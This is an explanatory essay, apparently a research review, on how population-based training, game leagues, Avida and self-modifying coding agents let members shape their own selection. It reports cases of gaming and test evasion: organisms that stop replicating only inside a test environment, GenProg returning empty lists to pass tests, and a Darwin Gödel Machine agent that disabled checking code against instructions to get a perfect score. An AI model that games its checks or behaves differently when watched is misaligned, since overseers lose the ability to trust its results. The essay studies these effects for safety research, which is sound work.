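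For the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount factor of zero. This learner keeps a running average of the reward each action has earned and takes the action with the higher average, except that it chooses at random 10% of the time. If each action had followed cooperation half the time, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But a learner that habitually cooperates mostly earns 0 for cooperating, while one that habitually defects mostly earns −1/2 for defecting, so cooperation can look about as good as defection.

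In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner cooperated most of the time, and its averages for both actions stayed near −0.07. In the other runs it settled on defecting, with averages of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The cooperation persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

However, they had to arrange a favourable start by giving the learner one artificial memory of defecting and losing 1/2, and setting the initial state to cooperation. Without a start like this, it always learned to defect. The Q-learning result shows that correlation can sustain cooperation, but it is poor evidence that correlation will often start it. Copying has an advantage in starting cooperation, because a population begins with members whose habits vary and the workers can pick out the cooperative ones.

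### The simulated news recommender

The third experiment is a crude model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user visits, a small neural network predicts which type of article that user will click, and the site puts an article of that type at the top. Seeing the article makes users of that user's type slightly more interested in similar articles. It also makes them more or less likely to return, depending on how much it interested them. The first effect is called concept shift, a change in what the same users click on, and the second is called covariate shift, a change in the mix of users.

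Krueger and colleagues gave each of 20 recommenders its own copy of the site, and all the copies started with the same users. In the PBT runs, the workers copied weights every ten steps according to accuracy and did not change the hyperparameters. They ran 20 trials, using the same random seeds with and without PBT.

PBT made the recommenders more accurate, and they improved faster. Their users' interests also drifted faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, though a single type usually took over, typically within a few hundred steps.

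A more accurate recommender might change its users more just because it shows them more of what they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared shift with and without PBT at equal accuracy. PBT was associated with more shift only when accuracy was above 60%, and with less shift at low accuracy. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive.

This is weaker evidence than the game provides. The simulated users change no matter what the recommender shows them, so PBT could affect only how fast and how much they change. The pattern also appeared only when the mix of users started nearly even and changed faster than the users' interests.

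Real users, unlike the simulated ones, can also resist a recommender's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who know that recommendations influence them and consume less in response. In the model, this lets them prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions and still get some value from the platform. A recommender facing such users would have less to gain from trying to change them.

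### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, in which the learners rotate through parallel copies of the environment in a fixed order. A learner acts once, collects its reward and moves on, and the next learner gets the conditions it left behind. If there are more environments than steps in the interval, no learner returns to the same one before the next copying step.

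In the game, a member that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to a rival. Copying depends on how members compare with one another, so this hurts the cooperator twice. Suppose a member defects with probability $p$ and the member before it in the rotation defects with probability $q$. Its expected reward is then

$$\frac{p}{2} - q,$$

compared with $-p/2$ if it always stays in the same environment. A member has no control over $q$, so it now scores higher by defecting more, and copying and gradient steps push in the same direction.

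Context swapping reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly the level of learners without PBT in both tests, and none of the Q-learners settled into cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, in which members still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Chance may have contributed, because small populations drift quickly when workers copy members at every step.

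The technique also helps to show why cooperation spread. It only redirects the future benefit, leaving the members' possible moves and the reward table unchanged. Cooperation largely disappeared under this change, so it had probably spread because it improved the cooperator's own later score. In Sober's terms, there was selection for cooperation, not just selection of it.

Context swapping failed in the recommender simulation. It had no noticeable effect on the speed or amount of shift under PBT, and without PBT it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues suggest it failed because the copies of the site diverged, so the best recommendations on one were no longer the best on another. For example, a recommender that has learned to serve sports fans does badly when it moves to a site whose remaining users want celebrity news. Swapping therefore suits environments that stay similar, and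 persistent environments that every member can reshape may not stay similar for long.

Hiding an incentive also restricts a system less than forbidding a behaviour does. A recommender with no incentive to change its readers may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive, since people also change their minds for good reasons, and a system rewarded for preserving their opinions might try to prevent that.

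### Niche construction

Animals and plants also change the conditions under which they are selected, which biologists call niche construction. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) gives two criteria for it: an organism must significantly modify its environment, and the change must affect selection on it or another organism. A third criterion, that a population evolves in response, identifies cases where niche construction has affected evolution. For example, a beaver's dam creates a pond, and life in the pond affects selection on the beavers' social behaviour and vulnerability to disease.

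The one-player game meets all three criteria, though in a very small way. Each move changes the next reward, the change affects which members the workers copy, and the population becomes more cooperative as a result.

The game also has a counterpart to what Laland and colleagues call ecological inheritance. A dam can outlast the beavers that built it, so later beavers inherit the pond along with their genes. In PBT, a copy inherits weights from its source but takes over the conditions left by the slot's previous occupant, which may have belonged to a rival lineage. A member that works to improve its environment therefore benefits only if its lineage still holds the slot when the improvement starts to help.

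Biologists have studied the same problem of who gets the benefit. Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2022), in *The factors that favor adaptive habitat construction versus non‐adaptive environmental conditioning*, simulated organisms that could improve their local habitat. Doing so reduced the builder's survival by at most about 1%, and everyone in the local group benefited. Selection favoured construction more when the benefit was likely to reach the builder or its close relatives. This is more likely when groups are small, when individuals seldom move, and when they face selection where they built.

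Context swapping removes that last condition by moving every member after it has built and before it can benefit. The comparison also suggests a possible weakness. After many rounds of copying, most of the population may descend from one member, so the next occupant of an environment may well be a relative. That alone would not restore cooperation, because in a thoroughly mixed population defectors' relatives benefit as often as cooperators' relatives. But if copies tended to end up next to their sources in the rotation, cooperators would mostly help other cooperators.

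Scheiner and colleagues also distinguish construction that selection has favoured from changes that organisms make incidentally, as earthworms do to soil by burrowing. The same distinction applies to the recommender. Its users changed even without PBT, and that part of the shift is incidental. Only the additional shift under PBT can count as evidence that copying favoured agents that changed their users.

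Biologists disagree about how much niche construction adds to evolutionary theory. Laland and colleagues treat it as an evolutionary process in its own right, while *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* questions this and notes that biologists have studied the underlying effects since Darwin. The argument about PBT doesn't depend on who is right, because both sides accept that organisms can alter the selection they face. The unit tests suggest that members of a PBT population can too.

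### From investment to self-interest

These results count against the claim that members influence their selection only by doing better at the task the designers set. In the game, the designers chose the rewards, the slots and the copying rule, and they trained every learner to ignore the future. Selection still came to favour members that gave up reward at each step for better conditions at the next. Controlling the metric did not prevent this, because the metric measured performance in conditions that the members had helped to create.

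This behaviour falls far short of self-preservation. A policy that consists of one number cannot represent a plan or a wish to survive. No member could protect itself from being overwritten or obtain compute. The better conditions were a task resource only in the loosest sense, and a member maintained them by holding back, not by acquiring anything. In another environment, the same process might favour hoarding food for the next episode, but Krueger and colleagues did not test anything like that.

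The members' simplicity also limited what they could exploit. Because the score came from the last step of the interval, the best strategy would have been to cooperate until that step and then defect, for a score of 1/2. These learners could not do this because they could not count steps, but a network with a memory or a clock might be able to.

### Later work

Krueger, Maharaj, Shane Legg and Leike first presented the idea in a workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. No one seems to have published a replication of the PBT experiments, let alone one with large networks, though some recent work bears on parts of the result.

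Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied an outer loop that needs no population in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. They had a 4-billion-parameter language model attempt 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains, kept only the correct solutions, trained the next version on them, and repeated this. After five rounds, the model solved nearly three times as many block-stacking and box-pushing problems as at the start, and about five times as many planetary-rover problems. They prove that training on the accepted solutions is a special case of REINFORCE with a reward of one for acceptance and zero for rejection.

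They point out that something similar happens when people publish the chatbot answers they like and developers train later models on them. The public then acts as an outer loop with a reward that nobody wrote down. Their experiment could not show investment in future conditions, because every version faced the same problems. In public use, a model's answers can change what people ask next and which answers they accept, so such investment may be possible there.

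A discount factor of zero may also fail to produce short-sighted behaviour for reasons unrelated to copying. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents learned to choose between options with unknown payouts. They explored even when training gave no weight to later episodes, and their performance did not drop appreciably.

This matters for safety methods that depend on short-sighted training. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves its future prospects. This gives the agent no incentive to learn schemes whose benefits come several steps later, unless the overseer can see their value. If a developer ran many such agents in a PBT loop and copied those with the best final results, the copying could favour those schemes. Krueger and colleagues' results make this a reasonable worry,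 although their learners were far simpler than the agents *MONA* is meant for.

Krueger has also suggested using the game on language models, in *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*. He notes that the game tests learning algorithms, so anyone applying it to a finished model needs a way to tell the model its goal. A prompt might work, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the model might only be imitating a far-sighted person. He prefers to fine-tune the model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning, and would consider persistent cooperation fairly strong evidence that something was wrong with the model. But he warns that a capable model might recognise the test, because the 2020 paper is probably in its training data.

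## Influence through opponents in league training

In league training, members learn by playing against one another, so a member that finds a new attack changes what its rivals must learn to defend against. Whether this helps its own weights survive or spread depends on how the league replaces its members.

DeepMind's AlphaStar league trained agents to play StarCraft II, a game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player controls one of three races. In 2019, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server.

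### The AlphaStar league

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league with twelve learning members. Each of the game's three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. They all started from networks trained to imitate human players, and each used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days. They learned by gradient steps, mainly from a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training system periodically added frozen copies of members to the league as opponents, producing almost 900 players.

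| Kind of member | Opponents | When the system freezes a copy | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents in 35% of games, frozen players in most of the rest | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some games against their frozen versions while it wins under 20% | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every freeze |
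| League exploiter | Frozen players from the whole league | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With 25% probability after each freeze |

AlphaStar's exploiters got the same reward for winning as the other agents, and no reward for helping the main agent. They exposed flaws because of the opponents they were given. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019), a blog post about the finished system, nevertheless says that they focus on "helping the main agent grow stronger by exposing its flaws".

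Training against exploiters improved the main agents' performance in a simplified test with one race. Main agents trained without exploiters reached an internal rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824.

### Does the league copy winners over losers?

This procedure never copies a winning agent over a losing one, so no agent can gain a second slot. A main agent keeps its slot for the whole run, however badly it plays. When the system resets an exploiter, it restores the weights of the original imitation network.

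League training involves selection only in a weak sense. An exploiter that wins quickly gets a frozen copy into the league sooner, so its behaviour has some effect on copying. But a frozen copy never learns and has no descendants, so a useful trait cannot build up over generations of copies. Agents improve mostly through gradient learning, against opponents supplied by the league. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the pool of past policies in such methods as a curriculum for the current policy.

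An earlier version of AlphaStar may have involved more selection. *AlphaStar: An Evolutionary Computation Perspective* (Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius, 2019) describes it as a case of PBT, in which the winner's weights overwrite the loser's. However, DeepMind's announcement of that version, *AlphaStar* (January 2019), describes new competitors branching off from existing ones while the system froze the originals, so copying added members without overwriting any. The announcement gives no rule for choosing which competitors to branch, so it is hard to tell how strongly branching favoured winners.

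### How win rates affect the schedule

Behaviour has a larger effect on who plays whom. AlphaStar's scheduler uses prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which gives each frozen opponent a share of the games proportional to $f(x)$, where $x$ is the learner's chance of beating it. The default, $f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$, favours opponents that the learner seldom beats, and a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest ones. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the scheduler uses $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$, which favours opponents about as strong as the learner.

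For example, suppose a learner has three possible opponents. The last column uses the exponent 1/2 from *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a simple fighting game.

| How often the learner beats the opponent | Share of games with $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p = 2$ | With $f_{\text{var}}$ | With $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 16% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% | 37% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% | 47% |

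With $p = 2$, the hardest opponent gets 71% of the learner's games because of how it plays, but these games train only the learner. If the learner improves until it beats this opponent 60% of the time, and nothing else changes, the opponent's share falls to 38%. A frozen player's success therefore leads the others to practise against it until it stops winning, whereas success in PBT leads to more copies, which can lead to further success.

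The same thing happens to exploiters as a group. Suppose one learns a surprise attack with a few early units. The main agents then play its frozen copy often and learn to defend. Later exploiters start from the same imitation network, but the attack no longer works. Vinyals and colleagues report that the main exploiters performed worse as training went on, and take this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) built their own version of the AlphaStar league in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, and its exploiters also gradually stopped finding weaknesses.

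An exploiter changes the conditions for its successors, but this has little effect on its own selection. By the time the main agents have learned from a main exploiter's frozen copy, the exploiter's slot no longer holds the weights that were copied.

Other leagues give win rates less influence. *FootsiesGym* has a fixed number of slots for past snapshots of the learner. A snapshot that is hard to beat gets more games, but it stays no longer than the others because the program replaces snapshots at random. The scheduler in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* favours recent snapshots, regardless of their win rates.

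### Schedules for language models

Developers now also train language models against one another. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the development from AlphaStar to systems such as one that trains a defender model against a varied population of attackers. These attackers play much the same role as exploiters.

It is less clear that these models benefit from facing their hardest opponents. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trains a pool of eight models through duels and uses mathematics problems to compare four ways of choosing opponents. A single-model baseline scored 0.857. Always choosing the hardest opponents gave 0.861, the smallest improvement, while moving gradually towards harder ones gave 0.878. The differences are small, and the default schedule, which scored 0.865, ran for eight rounds while the others ran for two. In *Enhancing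 Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), plain self-play worked better than training against any other opponent tried, but an agent that trains only against itself has no other members whose learning it could influence.

### Losing on purpose

The reset rules seem to favor exploiters that do worse. A main exploiter that beats the main agents has its weights reset, while one that wins only 69% of its games keeps its weights and continues training. This raises the question of whether an exploiter could gain by losing on purpose.

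A main exploiter that would have succeeded after 1 billion steps can delay its reset until the limit of 4 billion. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports that 4 billion steps took AlphaStar about a day. The exploiter leaves one frozen copy whether it resets early or at the limit.

A league exploiter could gain more, because it has only a 25% chance of being reset at each freeze and so lasts for four freezes on average. Four freezes take 2 billion steps if it succeeds every half a billion steps, but 8 billion if it is always frozen at the time limit. Holding back would therefore make its weights last four times as long, but it would still leave only four frozen copies on average.

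Gradient learning does not train an exploiter to hold back to avoid a reset. Its reward comes from each match and the reset happens outside the match, so losing deliberately only lowers its reward. Copying does not favor holding back either, because an exploiter that holds back cannot spread to another slot, and its eventual reset erases the behavior.

Slow exploiters would still be overrepresented at any given moment. Suppose half of all new main exploiters succeed after 1 billion steps and half reach the limit of 4 billion without succeeding. The slow ones then occupy the slot 80% of the time. Each new exploiter would be no more likely to be slow than the last, but someone who inspected the league occasionally might conclude that it was selecting for exploiters that fail.

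This could change if exploiters inherited weights from earlier exploiters, as some did in TStarBot-X, Tencent's league for the same game. Han and colleagues had much less computing power than DeepMind, and exploiters that restarted from the imitation network could hardly catch up with the main agent in the time available. They therefore introduced two kinds of exploiter that build on earlier ones:

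- An *evolutionary exploiter* restarts from whichever past exploiter of its kind has the best win rate against the main agent.
- An *adaptive evolutionary exploiter* restarts from a past exploiter that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. If several qualify, it takes the one closest to 50%. If none does, it restarts from the imitation network.

The evolutionary exploiters bring back selection for winning, but the adaptive ones select for being slightly weaker than the main agent. In Han and colleagues' example, the second model wins more than half its games, so the third starts from scratch. The main agent then improves, the second model's win rate drops to 48%, and the fourth model inherits from the second.

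Under this rule, an inherited tendency to hold back could help a lineage. A branch that ended at 49% would continue immediately, while one that ended at 60% would wait for the main agent to catch up. But the delay is usually temporary, and the gradient steps still reward exploiters only for winning, which would work against the tendency.

Some of Huang and colleagues' exploiters always restart from the main agent's latest weights. The main agent's lineage therefore spreads into those exploiters' slots regardless of how well the main agent plays.

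### Harming rivals to keep a slot

AlphaStar's members never compete for slots, so a member can't keep its place by pushing another down the ranking, as it could in PBT. Suppose four PBT members play a game together and collect 30, 20, 12 and 10 apples, and a worker then copies the highest scorer over the lowest. With three more apples, the last member would have passed the third and kept its slot.

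The last member could also have kept its slot by harming a rival. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) uses PBT in two games where a player can give up 1 point to "tag" another player, who loses 50. If the last member tags the one with 12 apples, its own score falls to 9 and its rival's falls to −38. The worker then overwrites the rival instead, although the tag reduced the group's total by 51 points.

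Biologists call behaviour spiteful if it harms both the one who does it and someone else. Tagging is spiteful in terms of points, since both agents lose some, but here it leads to more copies of the tagger. If a tag loses the tagger $c$ points and its rival $h$ points, it puts the tagger ahead of any rival that led it by less than $h - c$ points. Like the bullying hens, the tagger influences selection through the conditions, because it gets no better at collecting apples but lowers its rival's score.

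Spite helps a member only if copying depends on how members score relative to each other. If the worker overwrote every member that scored below 11, tagging a rival would not have saved the last member. Spite also differs from ordinary good play only in some games. In a two-player game such as StarCraft, one player's win is the other's loss, so harming the opponent is the same as playing well.

### Why spite weakens in large populations

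A member that harms one rival helps all the others as well, because they also move up relative to the victim. Suppose that a population has $N$ members, who meet at random over many games, and that one of them tags rivals indiscriminately. Each tag costs it $c$ and lowers the average score of its $N-1$ rivals by $h/(N-1)$. Relative to the average rival, it gains

$$\frac{h}{N-1} - c.$$

With the point values used by Wang and colleagues, each tag gains the tagger 11.5 points relative to the average rival in a population of five, and about 4.6 in a population of ten. The gain disappears at 51 members, and in a population of 1,000 the tagger loses about 0.95 points per tag. The calculation assumes that tagging takes no time away from collecting apples, so in practice the gain would disappear in a smaller population.

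A member that could choose which opponents to weaken might do better, but this too is harder in a larger population. If workers overwrite the bottom 20%, the lowest-ranked of ten members must push two rivals below itself to avoid being overwritten, and the lowest-ranked of 1,000 must push down 200. It would also need access to the ranking and matches against the right rivals.

In a small population, selection on the designer's metric could spread spite even though every member ends up scoring worse on that metric. The relative gain in the formula doesn't depend on how many members tag, because taggers and non-taggers are equally likely to be victims. If all ten members of a population tag once per game, each loses 1 point for tagging and an average of 50 from being tagged, so their scores fall by an average of 51 and none of them gains on the others.

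Gradient steps would work against this because they optimize the member's own reward, which a tag lowers by a point, and not the ranking. The outcome would depend on whether copying acts faster than learning, as it does for cooperation in the one-player game of Krueger and colleagues.

### Evolving altruism

Wang and colleagues wanted PBT to produce the opposite of spite. They trained 50 agents, with five playing at a time, in two games where selfish play hurts the group:

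- In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning earns nothing.
- In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly where few are left, and not at all once an area is bare. Each player gains by picking quickly, but the group ends up with less.

As in Capture the Flag, some of the agents had an inner reward that PBT could change. A tiny neural network computed it from how much reward each of the five players had recently received, so an agent could be rewarded or penalized for other players' success. The gradient steps used this inner reward plus the ordinary points, but PBT chose which policies to copy using only each agent's own points, averaged over many games.

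The experiments varied who played with whom and how the inner rewards evolved. In assortative matchmaking, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped similar ones together. In another version, the reward networks formed a separate population. All five players in a game used the same reward network, and PBT selected reward networks by the group's total score.

| Matchmaking | Inner reward | Result |
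|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 points for the group in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random | Each agent has its own | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | Same as with random matchmaking |
| Assortative | Each agent has its own | Very high in both games |
| Random | Shared, selected for the group's score | About as high |

Under random matchmaking, an agent whose inner reward led it to clean the water helped four other players who might do nothing in return. Players who did nothing collected more apples than it did, so the workers would have copied them. Under assortative matchmaking, which groups cooperators together, most of the benefit went to other cooperators. Context swapping does almost the opposite, because it gives the benefit of cooperation to the next member in line, whether or not that member cooperates.

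Assortative matchmaking had no effect without an inner reward, although PBT could still have copied the more cooperative policies. Gradient learning probably removed cooperation from these policies faster than copying could spread it. An inner reward changes what the gradient steps optimize, so learning no longer works against cooperation.

The shared reward network also removes the advantage of spite, at least for the reward network itself. A tag lowers the group's total by 51 points, so a network that encouraged tagging would lower its own score. In Harvest, agents with individual reward networks tagged more than agents with the more successful kind of shared network. This may not have been spite, because Wang and colleagues included tagging so that players could punish freeloaders, and by the formula above, an agent gains almost nothing from indiscriminate tagging when there are 50 agents.

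The evolved reward networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for an agent to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, agents seem to have needed something more complicated, perhaps to stop the others from picking too many apples.

Assortative matchmaking creates a new way for agents to influence their own selection, because their behaviour in one game determines their partners in the next. In Cleanup, the program measured cooperation by how long an agent had spent cleaning in its last game. An agent that cleaned in one game could have been matched with cooperators in the next and left the cleaning to them. It would then have lost its good partners for the following game, so it would have had to alternate between cleaning and not cleaning, which requires some way of keeping track from one game to the next. The shared reward network works with random partners,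 so it does not create this opportunity.

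## Systems whose members can reach the scoring or the copying

A StarCraft agent in a league can change what its rivals learn, but it cannot copy itself or alter the program that scores it. Members of some other systems have more access. In Avida, small programs copy themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code. Its successor's agents, called hyperagents, can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves. In one side experiment, their code chose which agents would reproduce.

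| System | Who sets the metric | Who makes the copies | What behaviour can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avida | The designer decides which computations earn processor speed | Each program copies itself | How fast the program runs and how many steps a copy takes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The designers choose a benchmark | A fixed program picks the parents, and each parent writes its child's code | The agent's own tools and working methods |
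| Hyperagents, main experiments | The designers choose the tasks and the tests | As above | Also the procedure for writing later changes |
| Hyperagents, side experiment | As above | The newest agent's code picks the parents | Also the choice of parents |

### Programs that copy themselves

In *Is information a selectable trait?*, Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014) ran Avida with populations of 400 programs. Each population descended from one 100-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but do no other useful computation. A program copies itself one instruction at a time into another part of the computer's memory. Mutations occur when a random instruction occasionally replaces the one the program was copying.

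The environment also gives the programs random binary numbers. A program that performs certain logical operations on them, such as AND or OR, gets a faster processor. The experimenters rewarded nine operations. A program's fitness, meaning its expected rate of reproduction, is roughly

$$w \approx \frac{v}{m},$$

where $v$ is its processor speed and $m$ is the number of instructions it must execute to produce one copy.

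Suppose a program needs 400 instructions per copy, and a mutation adds a rewarded operation that takes 20 more instructions but doubles the program's speed. The program's fitness rises by a factor of $2 \times 400/420$, or about 1.9. A mutation that instead cut the instructions per copy from 400 to 210 would raise fitness by the same factor, although the designer offers no reward for efficient copying.

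Premise 2 of the argument against self-interest, that the designer sets the slots, the compute and the metric, is therefore only partly true of Avida. The designer caps the population and decides which operations increase a program's speed. But the software does not calculate any program's fitness during a run or compare programs. Programs that reproduce faster become more common, so Avida combines features of the breeder and ecosystem scenarios.

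A program in Avida gains processor time by its own behaviour and needs it to reproduce, so selection favours programs that get more of it. In these experiments, though, the rewards for computation never ran out, so a program did not have to take them from another program. The programs competed mainly for the 400 places in the population.

Mirmomeni and colleagues also used Avida to measure selection on particular traits. They tracked every program from one generation to the next and applied the Price equation. They found strong selection for the amount of information a program's code holds about its environment, weak selection on the code's length, and no selection on a marker that could not affect reproduction. Researchers could test for selection on hoarding in a PBT run in the same way, with a neutral marker as a control.

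### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolving programs that surprised their creators. One describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, a developer of Avida. The account does not name the software used, but the organisms ran faster if they performed tasks, as they do in Avida.

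Ofria was studying how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates. To separate this from the benefits of performing tasks, he tried to stop replication rates from rising. After each mutation, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. The test therefore recorded no improvement, and the organisms then replicated quickly in the main environment.

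Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

The benefit outweighed the risk, because the system tested an organism only when a mutation had just occurred, while its descendants inherited the benefit. Suppose performing the task doubles the replication rate, so performing it half the time multiplies the rate by 1.5 on average. Out of 100 such mutants, 50 survive the test. Two generations later, their descendants number $50 \times 1.5^2$, or about 113, for every 100 descendants of 100 ordinary organisms.

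Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer gain by behaving differently in a separate test.

Nothing in the account suggests that the organisms understood the test. The main environment favoured fast replication, while the test removed fast replicators, so the organisms that did best replicated quickly except during the test. Stopping replication during the test saved them from deletion, as the file-locking trait saved the protected member in the population of ten.

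In plain PBT, a member that holds back while a worker scores it only lowers its own rank, so members do not face this kind of conflicting pressure. The conflict could appear if the designer added a second check, such as one that deleted high-scoring members for some unwanted behaviour. If that behaviour raised the score, selection could favour members that showed it during scoring but not during the check.

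### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Boudry and his critics disagree about whether the Darwin Gödel Machine counts as breeding. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with a single coding agent, made up of code that gives a language model its tools and instructions. The agent can edit this code, but the model's weights never change.

The system repeats this cycle:

1. A program picks parents from an archive of agents.
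2. A language model reads a log of a parent's failures and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The chance that the program picks agent $i$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

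where $\alpha_i$ is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solves and $n_i$ is its number of working children. The program never picks an agent with a perfect score.

A childless agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, compared with about 0.05 for one that solves a fifth, so it is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight also falls to 0.05. But those children have their own weights, so a successful lineage still gets more chances to reproduce.

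After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler versions, using a subset of Polyglot:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
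| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Always picking the highest scorer worked less well, perhaps for the same reason that plain PBT settled on low learning rates too early. An agent's current score only imperfectly predicts how well its descendants will do, and the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored below their own parents. The comparison is not very precise because runs are expensive to repeat, with one SWE-bench run costing about $22,000. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7%.

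The program chooses which agents in this system reproduce, but a chosen agent writes its child's code. The parent therefore produces the variation that breeders mostly leave to chance. A better editing tool helps the agent's lineage by raising the agent's own score and by making the agent better at improving its children.

The archive keeps every working agent, so an agent gains nothing by resisting deletion. But its lineage must keep the ability to edit code. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of new agents could still do so, and the program discarded the rest. This is closer to Drexler's picture of organisms that must maintain themselves to leave descendants than anything in plain PBT is.

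Some of the agents' improvements came from using more compute. For example, an agent might attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best solution. Zhang and colleagues note that the better agents cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. The selection rule rewarded an agent for using more compute only if this helped it solve more tasks.

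### High scores without solutions

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to work on a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model's output sometimes included made-up results from tools it had not run. They ran the system for 150 rounds and scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well the agents prevented this.

One agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had not solved the problem. It had changed a part of its own code that the check relied on, despite an instruction not to.

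The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They found that this kind of gaming happened more often when the functions were visible, but do not report how much more often. Hiding the functions therefore seems to have reduced the gaming but not stopped it.

The checking functions did not change, but they depended on code inside the agent, which the agent had disabled. Because that code was part of how the agent was measured, it is reasonable to count this as influence through the rule. In an ordinary PBT run, the equivalent would be a network that could alter how the game's points were reported.

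A system that can game its score does not always do so. In the SWE-bench run, the model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so it could have suggested writing the answers into an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The best SWE-bench agent also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as much as the original agent. Memorised SWE-bench answers would not explain that gain. The model was told to propose improvements that were not specific to any one problem, which may have helped.

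Gaming the scoring was common long before language models. Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected. Several of their examples come from GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty programs and breeds the candidates that pass the most tests. When researchers used it on a sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted.

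In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that contained the correct answers, and the tests then gave every candidate a perfect score. The deletion helped the candidate's rivals as much as itself, so selection did not favour it. With every score tied, later changes in the population would be random drift. By contrast, the program that returned an empty list outscored its rivals, so it would leave more copies.

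The collection is poor evidence of how often gaming happens, because researchers submitted anecdotes that surprised them, and the editors chose 32 of the 90. But the examples come from many kinds of system, and most needed only a flaw in the score and enough variation to produce something that exploited it.

### Agents that change how they change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the designers wrote the procedure that turned failures into proposed improvements, and the agents could not alter it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which performs the task, and a meta agent, which can modify both the task agent and itself.

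In one set of runs, hyperagents predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers and designed rewards for training a simulated robot. After 100 rounds, the best agents predicted 71% of the decisions correctly, compared with 63% for a published AI reviewer. Their score on the robot task rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The original agent had scored zero on the papers only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

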